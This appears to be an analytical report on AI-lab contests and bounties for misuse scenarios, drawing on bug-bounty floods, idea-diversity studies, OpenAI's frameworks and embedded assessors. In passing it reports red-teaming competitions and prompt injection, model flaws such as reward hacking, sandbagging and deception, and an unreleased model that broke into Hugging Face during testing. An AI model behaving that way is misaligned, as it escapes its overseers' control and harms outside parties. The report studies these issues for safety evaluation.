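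A fairer test would compare similar projects over the same months, some that kept paying and some that stopped, all using the same definition of a vulnerability. The curl team has since adopted a stricter standard, as Stenberg explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, so even its own confirmation rates are no longer strictly comparable over time.

Whatever the cause, the number of reports rose after the payments ended, so organisers of a scenario contest can't count on a smaller prize to limit entries. They would also find it harder than Stenberg did to notice a fall in quality, because they have no share of confirmed entries to track.

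### Closing the door, or narrowing it

In March 2026, Google tightened the rules of its bounty for open-source software, demanding stronger proof for some reports and ending rewards for some minor flaws. It later closed one of its programmes to most reports. In *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, Keverenge (2026) writes that some reports contained made-up explanations of how a flaw could be triggered, while others described real coding mistakes in places where they did no harm.

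The stricter rules weren't enough, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the programme. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google blaming automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google still accepts reports about the software supply chain and plans an update in early 2027, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). It has pointed researchers to its other bounties in the meantime, but the suspension turns away valid reports of product vulnerabilities as well as invalid ones.

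Smaller organisations took similar steps. heise online's *Due to AI* reports that Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended payments and now accepts AI-assisted reports only if people have checked them by hand. The Internet Bug Bounty, which covers open-source software, stopped taking submissions at the end of March.

GitHub kept its bounty open. It first told researchers they could use any AI tools, provided they checked the results and sent a working demonstration. In July it added a permanent invited tier with much higher rewards and cut what it pays everyone else.

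| Severity of the flaw | Public tier | Invited tier |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Researchers qualify for the invited tier with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. In the public tier, people whose HackerOne record falls short of a set standard can make up to four initial submissions while they build that record.

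Track-record rules like these save a great deal of reading. Suppose a programme receives 900 reports from newcomers, of which 5% are real, and 100 from regulars, of which 40% are real. Shutting out the newcomers would cut the reading by 90%. It would also lose 45 of the 85 real flaws. (These figures are invented.)

GitHub's cap is less restrictive than that. Someone who has noticed a single serious flaw needs only one submission, though the reward is at most a third of what an invited researcher would get for the same flaw. The cap is harder on beginners. If 15% of a beginner's reports are right, the chance of at least one success in four attempts is 48%, and it falls to 19% if only 5% are right.

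Newcomers matter because, according to Stenberg, they send most of the reports that projects like curl receive. A rule that favours regulars also goes against Maillart and colleagues' advice to recruit new people.

Track records would be even less suitable for a scenario contest. GitHub's engineers can check whether a researcher's past reports were right, but winning a scenario contest shows only that the judges liked an entry. If the judges tend to overlook slow or technical dangers, inviting past winners back would repeat the mistake.

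Since 26 October, the maintainers of curl have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that anyone can help assess them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw. An organiser collecting plans for catastrophic misuse could hardly ask people to post them in public.

### Are AI-generated ideas any good?

Finding a flaw in software differs from thinking of a danger. Researchers have directly compared ideas from people with ideas from AI, but the main experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so they are better evidence about how people use AI than about how good AI's ideas are now.

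For *The Crowdless Future?*, Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2024) ran a contest for business ideas that would reduce waste. It attracted 125 people, and the researchers produced rival entries by prompting a language model. The 300 judges rated the human ideas as more novel, both on average and among the most novel entries, but gave the AI-assisted ideas higher scores for overall quality, including financial and environmental value. The AI-assisted entries did better when the researchers told the model to make each idea different from its previous ones.

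*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* found the opposite on novelty, with reviewers rating AI-generated research ideas as more novel than those of human specialists. The comparison's design favored the AI system, which generated thousands of ideas and put forward the best, while each specialist wrote one on request. Only about 200 of the roughly 4,000 ideas the system generated on a topic were not duplicates.

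In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ideas were as good as they looked. They randomly assigned human and AI ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote up the results. Reviewers then judged the finished projects. Scores for the AI ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the AI ideas lost their lead.

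That result matters for anyone who judges ideas on paper, because the weaknesses of the AI ideas became clear only when people tried them. Newer models may produce ideas that hold up better in testing. They probably also write more convincingly, so judges can't assume that a polished entry has fewer hidden faults.

Stenberg noticed a similar problem with flaws that AI finds in curl, where many recent reports rely on strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. A model can just as easily produce misuse scenarios that may be technically possible but that hardly anyone would attempt.

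He also wrote in May 2026 that AI tools had found many new examples of known kinds of error, but no new kind. Models have improved since then, and one project's experience doesn't establish what they can't do. But an organiser looking for "unknown unknowns" wants new kinds of danger, which are harder to find than more examples of old ones.

### Better ideas that are more alike

AI can improve each person's idea while making the whole collection less varied. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them get one or more ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, and the least creative writers gained the most. But those stories were more similar to one another than the stories people wrote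 alone.

*ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reports the same pattern in a reanalysis of earlier experiments. In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine people working separately with ChatGPT came up with the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

More careful prompting can make a model's ideas more varied. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) found that GPT-4 produced ideas nearly as varied as a group of people's when it was prompted to work through the task in steps. That helps someone who wants many different ideas, but a contest entrant wants one good idea and can't see what the model has suggested to everyone else.

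Reports to the Linux kernel suggest that stronger models haven't removed the overlap. In a comment reproduced by Willison, Willy Tarreau, a developer who works on the kernel's security list, said it used to receive two or three reports a week and was getting five to ten a day in 2026. He said most were now correct, but every day different people were reporting the same bug as each other, which had never happened before. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained in May of "different people finding the same things with the same tools".

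Some of this duplication is innocent, since two good tools ought to find the same bug if it really is in the code. Duplicate bug reports waste time but don't mislead anyone about how many bugs there are. With misuse scenarios, however, an organiser may mistake duplicates for a sign that many people are independently worried about the same danger.

### How many views are in 500 entries?

Suppose 500 people enter a scenario contest, and each independently has a 1% chance of thinking of a particular unusual threat and submitting it. The chance that at least one of them does is 99%. Now suppose that everyone instead asks one of four AI models for an idea and submits that model's top answer. If each model has a 1% chance of having the threat as its top answer, the 500 entries amount to only four attempts, and the chance that anyone submits the threat is at most 4%.

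| Where the 500 entries come from (all figures invented) | Separate attempts | Chance that someone submits the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people thinking for themselves | 500 | 99% |
| 100 people thinking for themselves, 400 using four models | 104 | 65% |
| 500 people using four models, with ten different approaches to each | 40 | 33% |
| 500 people using four models in the same way | 4 | 4% |

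The first row is too optimistic because people who read the same news also have similar ideas, and the last is too pessimistic because people word their requests differently and add knowledge of their own. AI would raise the chance for a threat that the models readily suggest. But in the last row, another 500 entrants who used the same models in the same way wouldn't help. They would only give the judges more to read, and judges with more to read tend to favour familiar ideas.

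Shared sources also make it harder to interpret how popular a topic is. If any two entrants' choices have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* entries carry about as much information about opinion as this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation *ρ* of 0.1 (also invented), 300 entries are equivalent to about ten independent views. If 70% of the entries concern persuasion, the margin of error on that share is about 5 percentage points for 300 independent entrants and 29 points for ten. The equivalent number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is ten here, however many people enter.

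In 2023, when fewer people used AI to write, OpenAI found that roughly 70% of its entrants emphasised persuasion. The same figure today could mostly reflect the misuse scenarios that a few popular models tend to generate.

### Should the organiser ask the model itself?

An AI company could find out which scenarios its own model would generate without holding a contest, by running the model thousands of times with varied instructions and grouping the answers. The contest could then reward only scenarios missing from this baseline, which would leave more room for submissions from people with first-hand knowledge.

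The curl maintainers have tried something like the first half of this. In late October they signed up for a service in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, scans open-source software for flaws. They received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one batch. After days of work they confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The other four weren't bugs, and one of those reports recommended a change that would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg thinks that without the scan, other people would probably have found the same things and reported them separately.

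The scan still gave the maintainers a lot of work for five minor vulnerabilities, and Stenberg is considering whether to continue. But in September a researcher at Anthropic had used the same scanner to find the first flaw since 2023 that curl rated "high" in severity. Asking the model directly can find serious problems as well as minor ones.

A baseline list made with only the company's own model would be limited to what that model tends to suggest, so the company would need to include other companies' models too. Publishing the list could create an information hazard, but entrants might not trust a secret list that the company could use to reject their ideas. To address this, the company could give the list to an independent referee before the contest opens.

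Keeping places for human knowledge also takes more than banning AI. A ban would be hard to enforce and would hurt the people an organiser most wants to hear from. A hospital pharmacist who has noticed a weakness in how staff check prescriptions may need AI to explain what a model could do with it, or to write three clear pages in a second language. The organiser should care more about where the idea came from than about who wrote the sentences.

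An open call could ask entrants what they have seen firsthand and how somebody could check it. An entrant can use AI to invent a career in hospital pharmacy, so the organiser would need to talk to the finalists. A short conversation would probably expose most of the impostors. Stenberg asks people who report flaws to explain the problem in a few sentences of their own. He argues that anyone who can't do this doesn't yet understand the problem well enough to report it.

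These questions would put off some informed people, such as fraud investigators who can't discuss their cases. The organiser could let them describe a weakness in general terms and keep the details private.

Keeping a misuse scenario confidential protects very little if a popular model would give it to anyone who asked. The Linux kernel's *security bugs* guidance similarly tells people to treat any bug they found with AI as already public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. A scenario that depends on years of experience inside a hospital or a bank is much more likely to be worth keeping confidential.

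## What have AI labs asked outsiders for since 2023?

Entrants to OpenAI's 2023 challenge could describe any danger that four of its models might help cause. In the main calls since then, the organiser has chosen most or all of the dangers and asked outsiders to find ways to bring them about.

| Call | Who chooses the threat | What entrants choose |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Challenge, 2023 | The entrant | The whole scenario |
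| UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, 2025 | The organisers, with 44 behaviours | The method |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss challenge, 2025 | Both, since OpenAI suggested topics | The flaw and the method |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, from March 2026 | Mostly OpenAI | The flaw, within listed areas |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty, 2026 | OpenAI, with five questions | The wording of one prompt |

### Lists fixed in advance

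The second row is the red-teaming competition with 1.8 million attempts. Gray Swan ran it in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Entrants tried to make unnamed models misbehave in ways set beforehand, such as revealing secrets or using tools for forbidden actions. Gray Swan paid $171,800 to 161 people (Gray Swan, 2025).

Five people tied for first place, each succeeding on 924 of the 968 possible combinations of 44 harmful behaviours and 22 models, or about 95%. The identical totals suggest that they had run out of combinations open to them, and the organisers had to rank them by speed. Entrants could not add harmful behaviours of their own to the list.

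A fixed list makes models comparable because everyone attacks them with the same goals. Attacks succeeded in 1.47% of conversations with the most robust model and 6.49% with the least robust, figures that a scenario contest can't produce. Gray Swan gave the full set of attacks to the sponsoring labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so that they could test their next models against it.

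The biology bounty on GPT-5.5 had a much shorter list, with only five questions. OpenAI invited people it already trusted to test biological safeguards, vetted new applicants, and required everyone to keep their prompts, the model's answers and their findings confidential. Applications closed on 22 June 2026, and the programme's page gives no outcome. Secrecy is reasonable when the subject is biological weapons, but it also means outsiders would not know if an entrant told OpenAI that it had picked the wrong five questions.

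### The gpt-oss challenge

OpenAI gave entrants more choice in August 2025, when it offered $500,000 in prizes for new flaws in two models called gpt-oss. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. As Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, points out, OpenAI cannot withdraw such models or enforce safeguards on them if a danger emerges later. The company hosted the contest on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, and listed topics of interest:

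- reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what the task was for
- deception and hidden motives
- sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, and awareness of being tested
- inappropriate use of tools, and leaks of data
- manipulation of the model's written reasoning

These are all ways a model can fail rather than harms to people. Weedon calls them entry points through which harm may arise, and notes that the challenge did not emphasise misinformation, child sexual abuse material or unhealthy attachment to chatbots. Those problems were already familiar, and OpenAI had asked for previously unreported flaws. But it was unclear which flaws OpenAI counted as known, or whether it had dealt with them, so entrants had to guess what would count as new. An organiser also can't learn which of its known problems is the worst from a contest that rewards only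 new flaws.

*Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, an account by Durner, one of the prizewinners, reports more than 600 submissions. Fifteen teams, some winners and some honourable mentions, presented at a closing workshop. Durner's talk covered ways to bypass the model's safeguards, leaks from documents supplied to the model, and sandbagging. Durner's favourite project by another team examined how the model selects which instructions to follow, and its finding also held for o4-mini, an OpenAI model outside the contest. Both projects stayed fairly close to the suggested topics, but two projects are too few to show how closely entrants as a whole followed them.

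### What the Safety Bug Bounty lets in

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty lists three areas: harmful behaviour by AI agents, exposure of OpenAI's confidential information, and ways of getting around its account controls, such as evading a ban. Only the first is mainly about harm to users.

The 50% rule for attacks that hijack a user's agent lets engineers reproduce a reported attack in a few tries. If an attack just meets the rule, an engineer who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. For an attack that works 1% of the time, the engineer would need about 300 tries to have a 95% chance. But an attacker who can reach many agents doesn't need a high success rate. An attack with a 1% success rate wouldn't qualify for the bounty, even though it would succeed about 10,000 times if it reached a million agents.

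OpenAI accepts reports of other harmful behaviour by agents if the reports show "plausible and material harm". It may also pay for a problem outside the three areas if the researcher identifies a direct path to user harm and specific ways to fix it ("actionable, discrete remediation steps").

That excludes harms spread thinly across many conversations. If a chatbot makes thousands of fraudsters slightly more convincing, each message it writes may look like an ordinary business letter, so there is no single fault to repair. The words "user harm" may exclude more, because the victim of a fraud may never have used the chatbot.

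The rules have narrowed since OpenAI chose its 2023 winners. Of the nine published titles, the bounty lists only prompt injection (slipping instructions to an AI system through text that it reads) by name. Someone could use a model to choose blackmail targets while the product worked as its makers intended, so there would be no bug to report.

### The case for narrow calls

A company can act on a narrow finding quickly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its products by two government bodies. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports on the safeguards against biological misuse. The reports led to product changes, better enforcement of the product's rules, and further training of the classifiers that screen for dangerous content. UK AISI judged that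 the safeguards became substantially stronger.

This account comes from OpenAI, and these testers were not members of the public. The UK team could use unreleased prototypes, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the systems that monitor for misuse. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures the team found would be much harder for a real attacker to reach. Still, the work led to a list of repairs, but OpenAI does not appear to have linked any product changes to the 2023 contest.

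A broad call can be worth more than a narrow one if somebody follows it up. Suppose a narrow call yields 12 findings, the company fixes 90% of them, and each fix prevents one unit of harm. That comes to 10.8 units. A scenario contest with ten winners, each describing a danger worth 50 units, would match it if each winner had a 2.2% chance of leading to effective action:

10 × 2.2% × 50 = 11

These numbers are invented. The required chance is low, but a company might not reach it if no staff are assigned to read the winning entries and act on them. Counting repairs also makes narrow calls look better than they are, because their rules allow few problems that can't be repaired.

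### Bounties for bias

Some organisations have offered rewards for finding unfair bias in AI systems, which is a more diffuse harm. One biased answer can look like a simple mistake, and the pattern may appear only when many people's answers are compared. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) found five such programmes, all run by American organisations. Their published prize pools ranged from $7,000 to $24,000, compared with $500,000 for gpt-oss.

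Twitter ran the first algorithmic bias bounty in 2021, after users complained of racial bias in its photo-cropping tool. Judges gave higher scores to harms that affected more people. The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, objected that this discourages people from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people.

Another proposal in the survey has a similar weakness, but it makes diffuse harms testable. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest that entrants identify a group of people for whom a model performs badly and submit a better model for that group. The organiser can then check the claim on held-back data. The reward can depend on the size of the group and of the improvement. If the organiser multiplied the two, cutting errors by 20 percentage points for 1% of users would score 0.2, while cutting them by one point for half of all users would score 0.5. The method also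 can't detect a bias against people who are missing from the data.

The winners of bias bounties mostly had technical backgrounds, even where the rules didn't require one. The US Department of Defense said entrants to its contest needed no coding experience, but a security professional won. Among other things, the winner found that a language model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume senior officers were men. A contest about planting trees, run by the nonprofit Humane Intelligence with the Indian Forest Service, had a separate level for written position papers. Its winners included people with backgrounds in ecology and economics. The subject may have attracted them as much as the format did, but a written level lets people who can't program enter.

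Companies have been slow to copy the idea. When Kucenko and colleagues searched in late 2024, Twitter was still the only company that had run a bias bounty on its own AI tool, which it had already partly retired. They list several deterrents: a bounty may look like an admission of bias, checking claims takes a lot of work, and a company might learn that it has to rebuild the system. A safety team that invites diffuse misuse scenarios would face at least the last two.

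### How OpenAI decides what to track

A company also decides which dangers to measure in its own models, and its choices affect what happens to an outsider's idea. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives practical definitions for two of its five conditions described earlier. A danger is "plausible" if someone can identify a causal path from the AI's ability to severe harm, and "measurable" if the company can build or adopt tests that closely track the danger.

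The launch post for the 2023 challenge had suggested four categories, and the 2025 framework treats them very differently.

| Category in 2023 | Treatment from April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Chemical and biological tracked; nuclear and radiological under research |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Under research |
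| Individualized persuasion | Outside the framework |

OpenAI also tracks AI self-improvement, which it used to group with autonomous replication. When a model reaches the "High" level in a tracked category, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have them during development.

Other developers also reserve their strictest measures for dangers they defined beforehand. Google DeepMind (2025) says it sharpened its definitions of critical capability levels to identify the threats that need the most rigorous treatment. In April 2026, it added another set of levels in some domains.

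### Why did OpenAI stop tracking persuasion?

OpenAI says it excludes persuasion risks from its Preparedness Framework because many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-made content, and because the risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that the company will deal with persuasion in other ways, including by limiting political campaigning with its tools and investigating influence operations.

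The framework doesn't specify which criteria persuasion fails. Severity is a likely one, because OpenAI defines severe harm by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and a manipulated election might not cause any of these on a provable scale. Measurement is probably another obstacle, because researchers can test whether a chatbot changes someone's mind, but such tests come nowhere near showing that it could change a government.

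About 70% of entrants to the 2023 contest emphasised persuasion, which OpenAI stopped tracking less than 16 months after entries closed. OpenAI's stated reasons don't mention the contest, so it is unclear whether the entries influenced the decision, or whether OpenAI considered them and disagreed.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change under a headline about mass manipulation and disinformation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework covers only dangers that somebody has named and can measure. He accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but he doesn't think this excuses OpenAI and wants persuasion kept at least as a research topic.

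OpenAI had some reason to treat persuasion separately, because a company can't hold a model to a limit it can't measure. But that is a weaker reason for leaving persuasion out of the research categories, which exist partly for dangers that nobody can yet measure rigorously.

### The rules in late 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI brought persuasion back under the name "harmful manipulation." Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, with influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI published this second framework to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. The legal requirements probably explain why persuasion returned. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its sample safety framework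 mainly on the EU's code of practice and also included harmful manipulation.

The new document sets a much lower bar for severity than the Preparedness Framework. It counts a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, whereas the framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no levels for it, though it sets them for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

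This argument has some merit, because an influence operation depends on accounts and audiences that a laboratory test can't reproduce. But monitoring works only while the company runs the model. OpenAI can't see what people do with gpt-oss on their own computers, so a test before release may be its only chance to notice the danger in an open-weight model.

In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after two events, which it describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Early evidence suggested that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wasn't monitoring the model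 that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

OpenAI's list had included cybersecurity since 2023, but this did not prevent the break-in by a model under test. The 2023 contest was not a natural place to predict it either, because entrants had to imagine a malicious person.

OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first Critical model for cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. It does not appear to have published a finished replacement by early December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges its safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release.

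OpenAI's Preparedness team ran the 2023 contest. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI says it remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report is right, it is less clear who at the company would follow up on a new scenario.

### Assessors inside the labs

In autumn 2026, AI companies began to let some outsiders work inside them. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their makers, argues for this access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release, but a dangerous model could do damage earlier, while only staff were using it. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't assess by testing the model alone. Apollo Research says tests of a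 final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look at training, tests and the models OpenAI's staff use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site checking how well the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

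No public call could give outsiders the access they need to check a lab's internal work. A bug hunter can attack a released product but can't report that a monitor was switched off during training, or that an internal test measures the wrong thing. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions a recent outside report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its model development, which contest entrants could not have measured.

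The assessors have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he spoke of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She values interviews with staff because "they tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

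OpenAI still has a large say in what outsiders test. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. But Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to learn what it could not examine. The biology bounty's confidentiality terms cover all communications between OpenAI and the testers.

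The published plans of Apollo Research and Transluce concern how models behave and how well OpenAI checks them. They do not cover how criminals might use a model that works as intended. A bank investigator who has noticed such a use would still have to report it from outside, and the Safety Bug Bounty would probably reject the report unless it included a specific flaw to fix.

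## Which misuse do open calls miss?

OpenAI's contest is now about three years old, long enough to compare what entrants proposed with what people have since done with AI. The comparison is rough because OpenAI published only nine titles and a remark about persuasion. A harm that doesn't appear there may have been the subject of many losing entries, so we can say only that it isn't known to have been proposed.

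Recorded misuse has grown steeply, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It singles out cyberattacks, "nudification" (using AI to make a clothed person in a picture look naked) and other sexual abuse material.

| Group | Kinds of harm | Comment |
|---|---|---|
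| Proposed and seen | Attacks that demand payment; blackmail and scams; prompt injection; political influence | Prompt injection is best documented in tests, and the effect of influence campaigns is unclear |
| Proposed, with no clear public case | A financial crisis; plane crashes; tampering with medical doses | All would be rare |
| Proposed, but hard to check from the title | Impeding medical care; identifying private information; reverse-engineering secrets | A successful case might never become public |
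| Seen, not known to be proposed | Nudification and sexual abuse material; harm to users' mental health; a break-in by an AI model during a test | The contest's rules excluded the break-in and most mental-health harm |

Extortion is the clearest match between a winning entry and a reported case. One winner wrote about running and scaling ransomware attacks, and Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a recent case of automated extortion over a database. Tenable sells security products, so it has some interest in making such cases sound important. Scams match less closely. Scammers now use AI to imitate voices and faces, but the winning title was about choosing targets, and victims rarely learn how a scammer picked them.

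Extortion and scams were already common online crimes in 2023, so anyone who added AI to each item on a list of existing crimes would have made both correct predictions.

The absence of an AI-caused financial crisis or plane crash says little about whether those entrants were wrong. If such a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 97% chance of three years without one. If the chance is 10% a year, three quiet years are still 73% likely. Someone who began evenly split between the two figures should now give the higher one a 43% chance of being right:

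0.729 / (0.729 + 0.970) ≈ 0.43

That is a small change of mind for three years of evidence, and it should probably be even smaller, because the models of 2023 and 2024 were much weaker than today's. The record can also change quickly. If the table had been compiled in August 2026, it would have missed the later rise in cyberattacks.

### Ordinary crime at lower cost

In November 2026 the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but it added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software designed for testing defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The software worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. In *The impact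 of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, and considers it unlikely to change their goals much.

The FBI gave a similar warning on 5 December. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that AI-enabled campaigns had been attacking organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. Another US agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

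An attack on Taiwan's government in July shows that AI misuse can have an ordinary aim. According to Tenable, nearly autonomous AI agents mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. Thieves have stolen personnel files for decades, but this theft was new in how little human work it seems to have required.

A contest that rewards uniqueness undervalues this kind of change. Take an old fraud that criminals attempt 1,000 times a year, with a 2% success rate and a loss of $5,000 each time. It costs victims $100,000 a year. If AI makes 50 times as many attempts affordable, the cost rises to $5 million, although nobody has had a new idea. A brilliant new fraud that one gang attempts ten times, with a 20% success rate and a loss of $100,000, costs $200,000. The second would make a much better contest entry. (All these figures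 are invented.)

OpenAI's graders also scored the scale of potential damage, which would have helped an entry about a common crime, and one winner wrote about "scaling" cyberattacks. So the contest caught at least some of this kind of danger. A future organiser could attract more entries about it by asking which existing crime would grow most if its labour costs fell by 90%. Fraud investigators could answer that from experience.

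It is less clear how much the answers would help. The NCSC says good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. If defenders already know what to do and haven't done it, another warning may achieve little.

### Sexual deepfakes and harm that builds up

Sexual deepfakes are the most striking absence from the published titles, since DALL·E 3, one of the four models in the call, generates images. One possible explanation is that OpenAI asked for something "catastrophic", while a fake image harms people one at a time. The idea was also well known by 2023, so it would probably have scored badly for uniqueness. And if the entrants resembled the bug hunters in Akgul and colleagues' survey, hardly any were women, who are the main targets. OpenAI has published nothing showing which of these explanations matters most, or whether entrants submitted the idea and lost.

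The omission may have done less harm than it seems. Casper and Mindermann describe the science of preventing image-based abuse as comparatively mature, and say the main obstacle is getting companies to standardise and adopt the safeguards. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Even a clever misuse scenario would not get companies to adopt these methods.

Slow harms are a more serious gap because people may not recognise them. Casper and Mindermann call for research on growing harms to users' mental health, for example from chatbots that reinforce a vulnerable person's harmful beliefs. Usually nobody intends such harm, and it would be hard to show in a three-page entry because the individual conversations may not look alarming. The researchers suggest real-world trials with a gradual rollout, as for a new medicine, and monitoring during use.

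Experts have been slow to notice this sort of danger before. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) lists chronic, cumulative effects among the things that technical risk assessments overlook. In its example, people had long known about coal-mining accidents, but scientists took much longer to discover what acid rain from coal power did to ecosystems.

### Dangers that only insiders know about

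Specialists have several reasons to stay away from open calls, so threats that depend on inside knowledge are probably under-represented. Nobody can confirm this from the public record, because outsiders wouldn't recognise a weakness in a news story if only people inside a hospital or bank understood it. Three of the nine titles concern medical care or aviation, so some specialised subjects did appear, but a title doesn't show whether the writer had inside knowledge.

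AI may be narrowing the gap in one area, though in the attackers' favour. In the post that Martin reports, the NCSC says that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. An attacker who can search that quickly has less need of an insider who knows where the key is. But searching a network won't reveal that nurses on a busy night shift skip one of the checks on a prescription, so organisers still need somebody who has done the job to identify weaknesses in how people work.

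### Harm with no malicious user

OpenAI required entrants to imagine a malicious actor, which would have excluded the 2026 incident in which one of OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI was trying to attack Hugging Face, but for Hugging Face it was still an intrusion.

This wasn't strictly misuse, so it fell outside the scope of a contest about misuse. But a company that wants to know how its models could do damage has to look for this as well as misuse. Casper and Mindermann say that AI systems' tendencies to undermine control are now a major problem for safety testing in practice. Embedded assessors are much better placed than contest entrants to study these tendencies, because they can examine training and internal tests.

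Palisade's Misalignment Bounty had the opposite rule and excluded deliberate abuse. Running both kinds of contest would cover more, but some cases would fit neither well. For instance, a criminal might tell an AI agent to steal files, and the agent might shut down a hospital's computers in the process. The shutdown would be a poor fit for a contest about malicious plans because the criminal didn't intend it, and Palisade's contest would exclude the case because the theft was deliberate.

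### The fault-tree experiments

Gaps like these matter more if readers of a threat list can't tell that it is incomplete. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in 1978 using a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that fails to start. Slovic and colleagues report the results in their 1980 paper.

The full tree had six main branches and a seventh labelled "all other problems". The researchers asked 93 students to divide 100 starting failures among the seven. On average, the students gave 26.4 to the battery, 19.5 to the starting system, 19.3 to fuel, 14.4 to ignition, 7.6 to the engine, 5.1 to mischief and 7.8 to all other problems.

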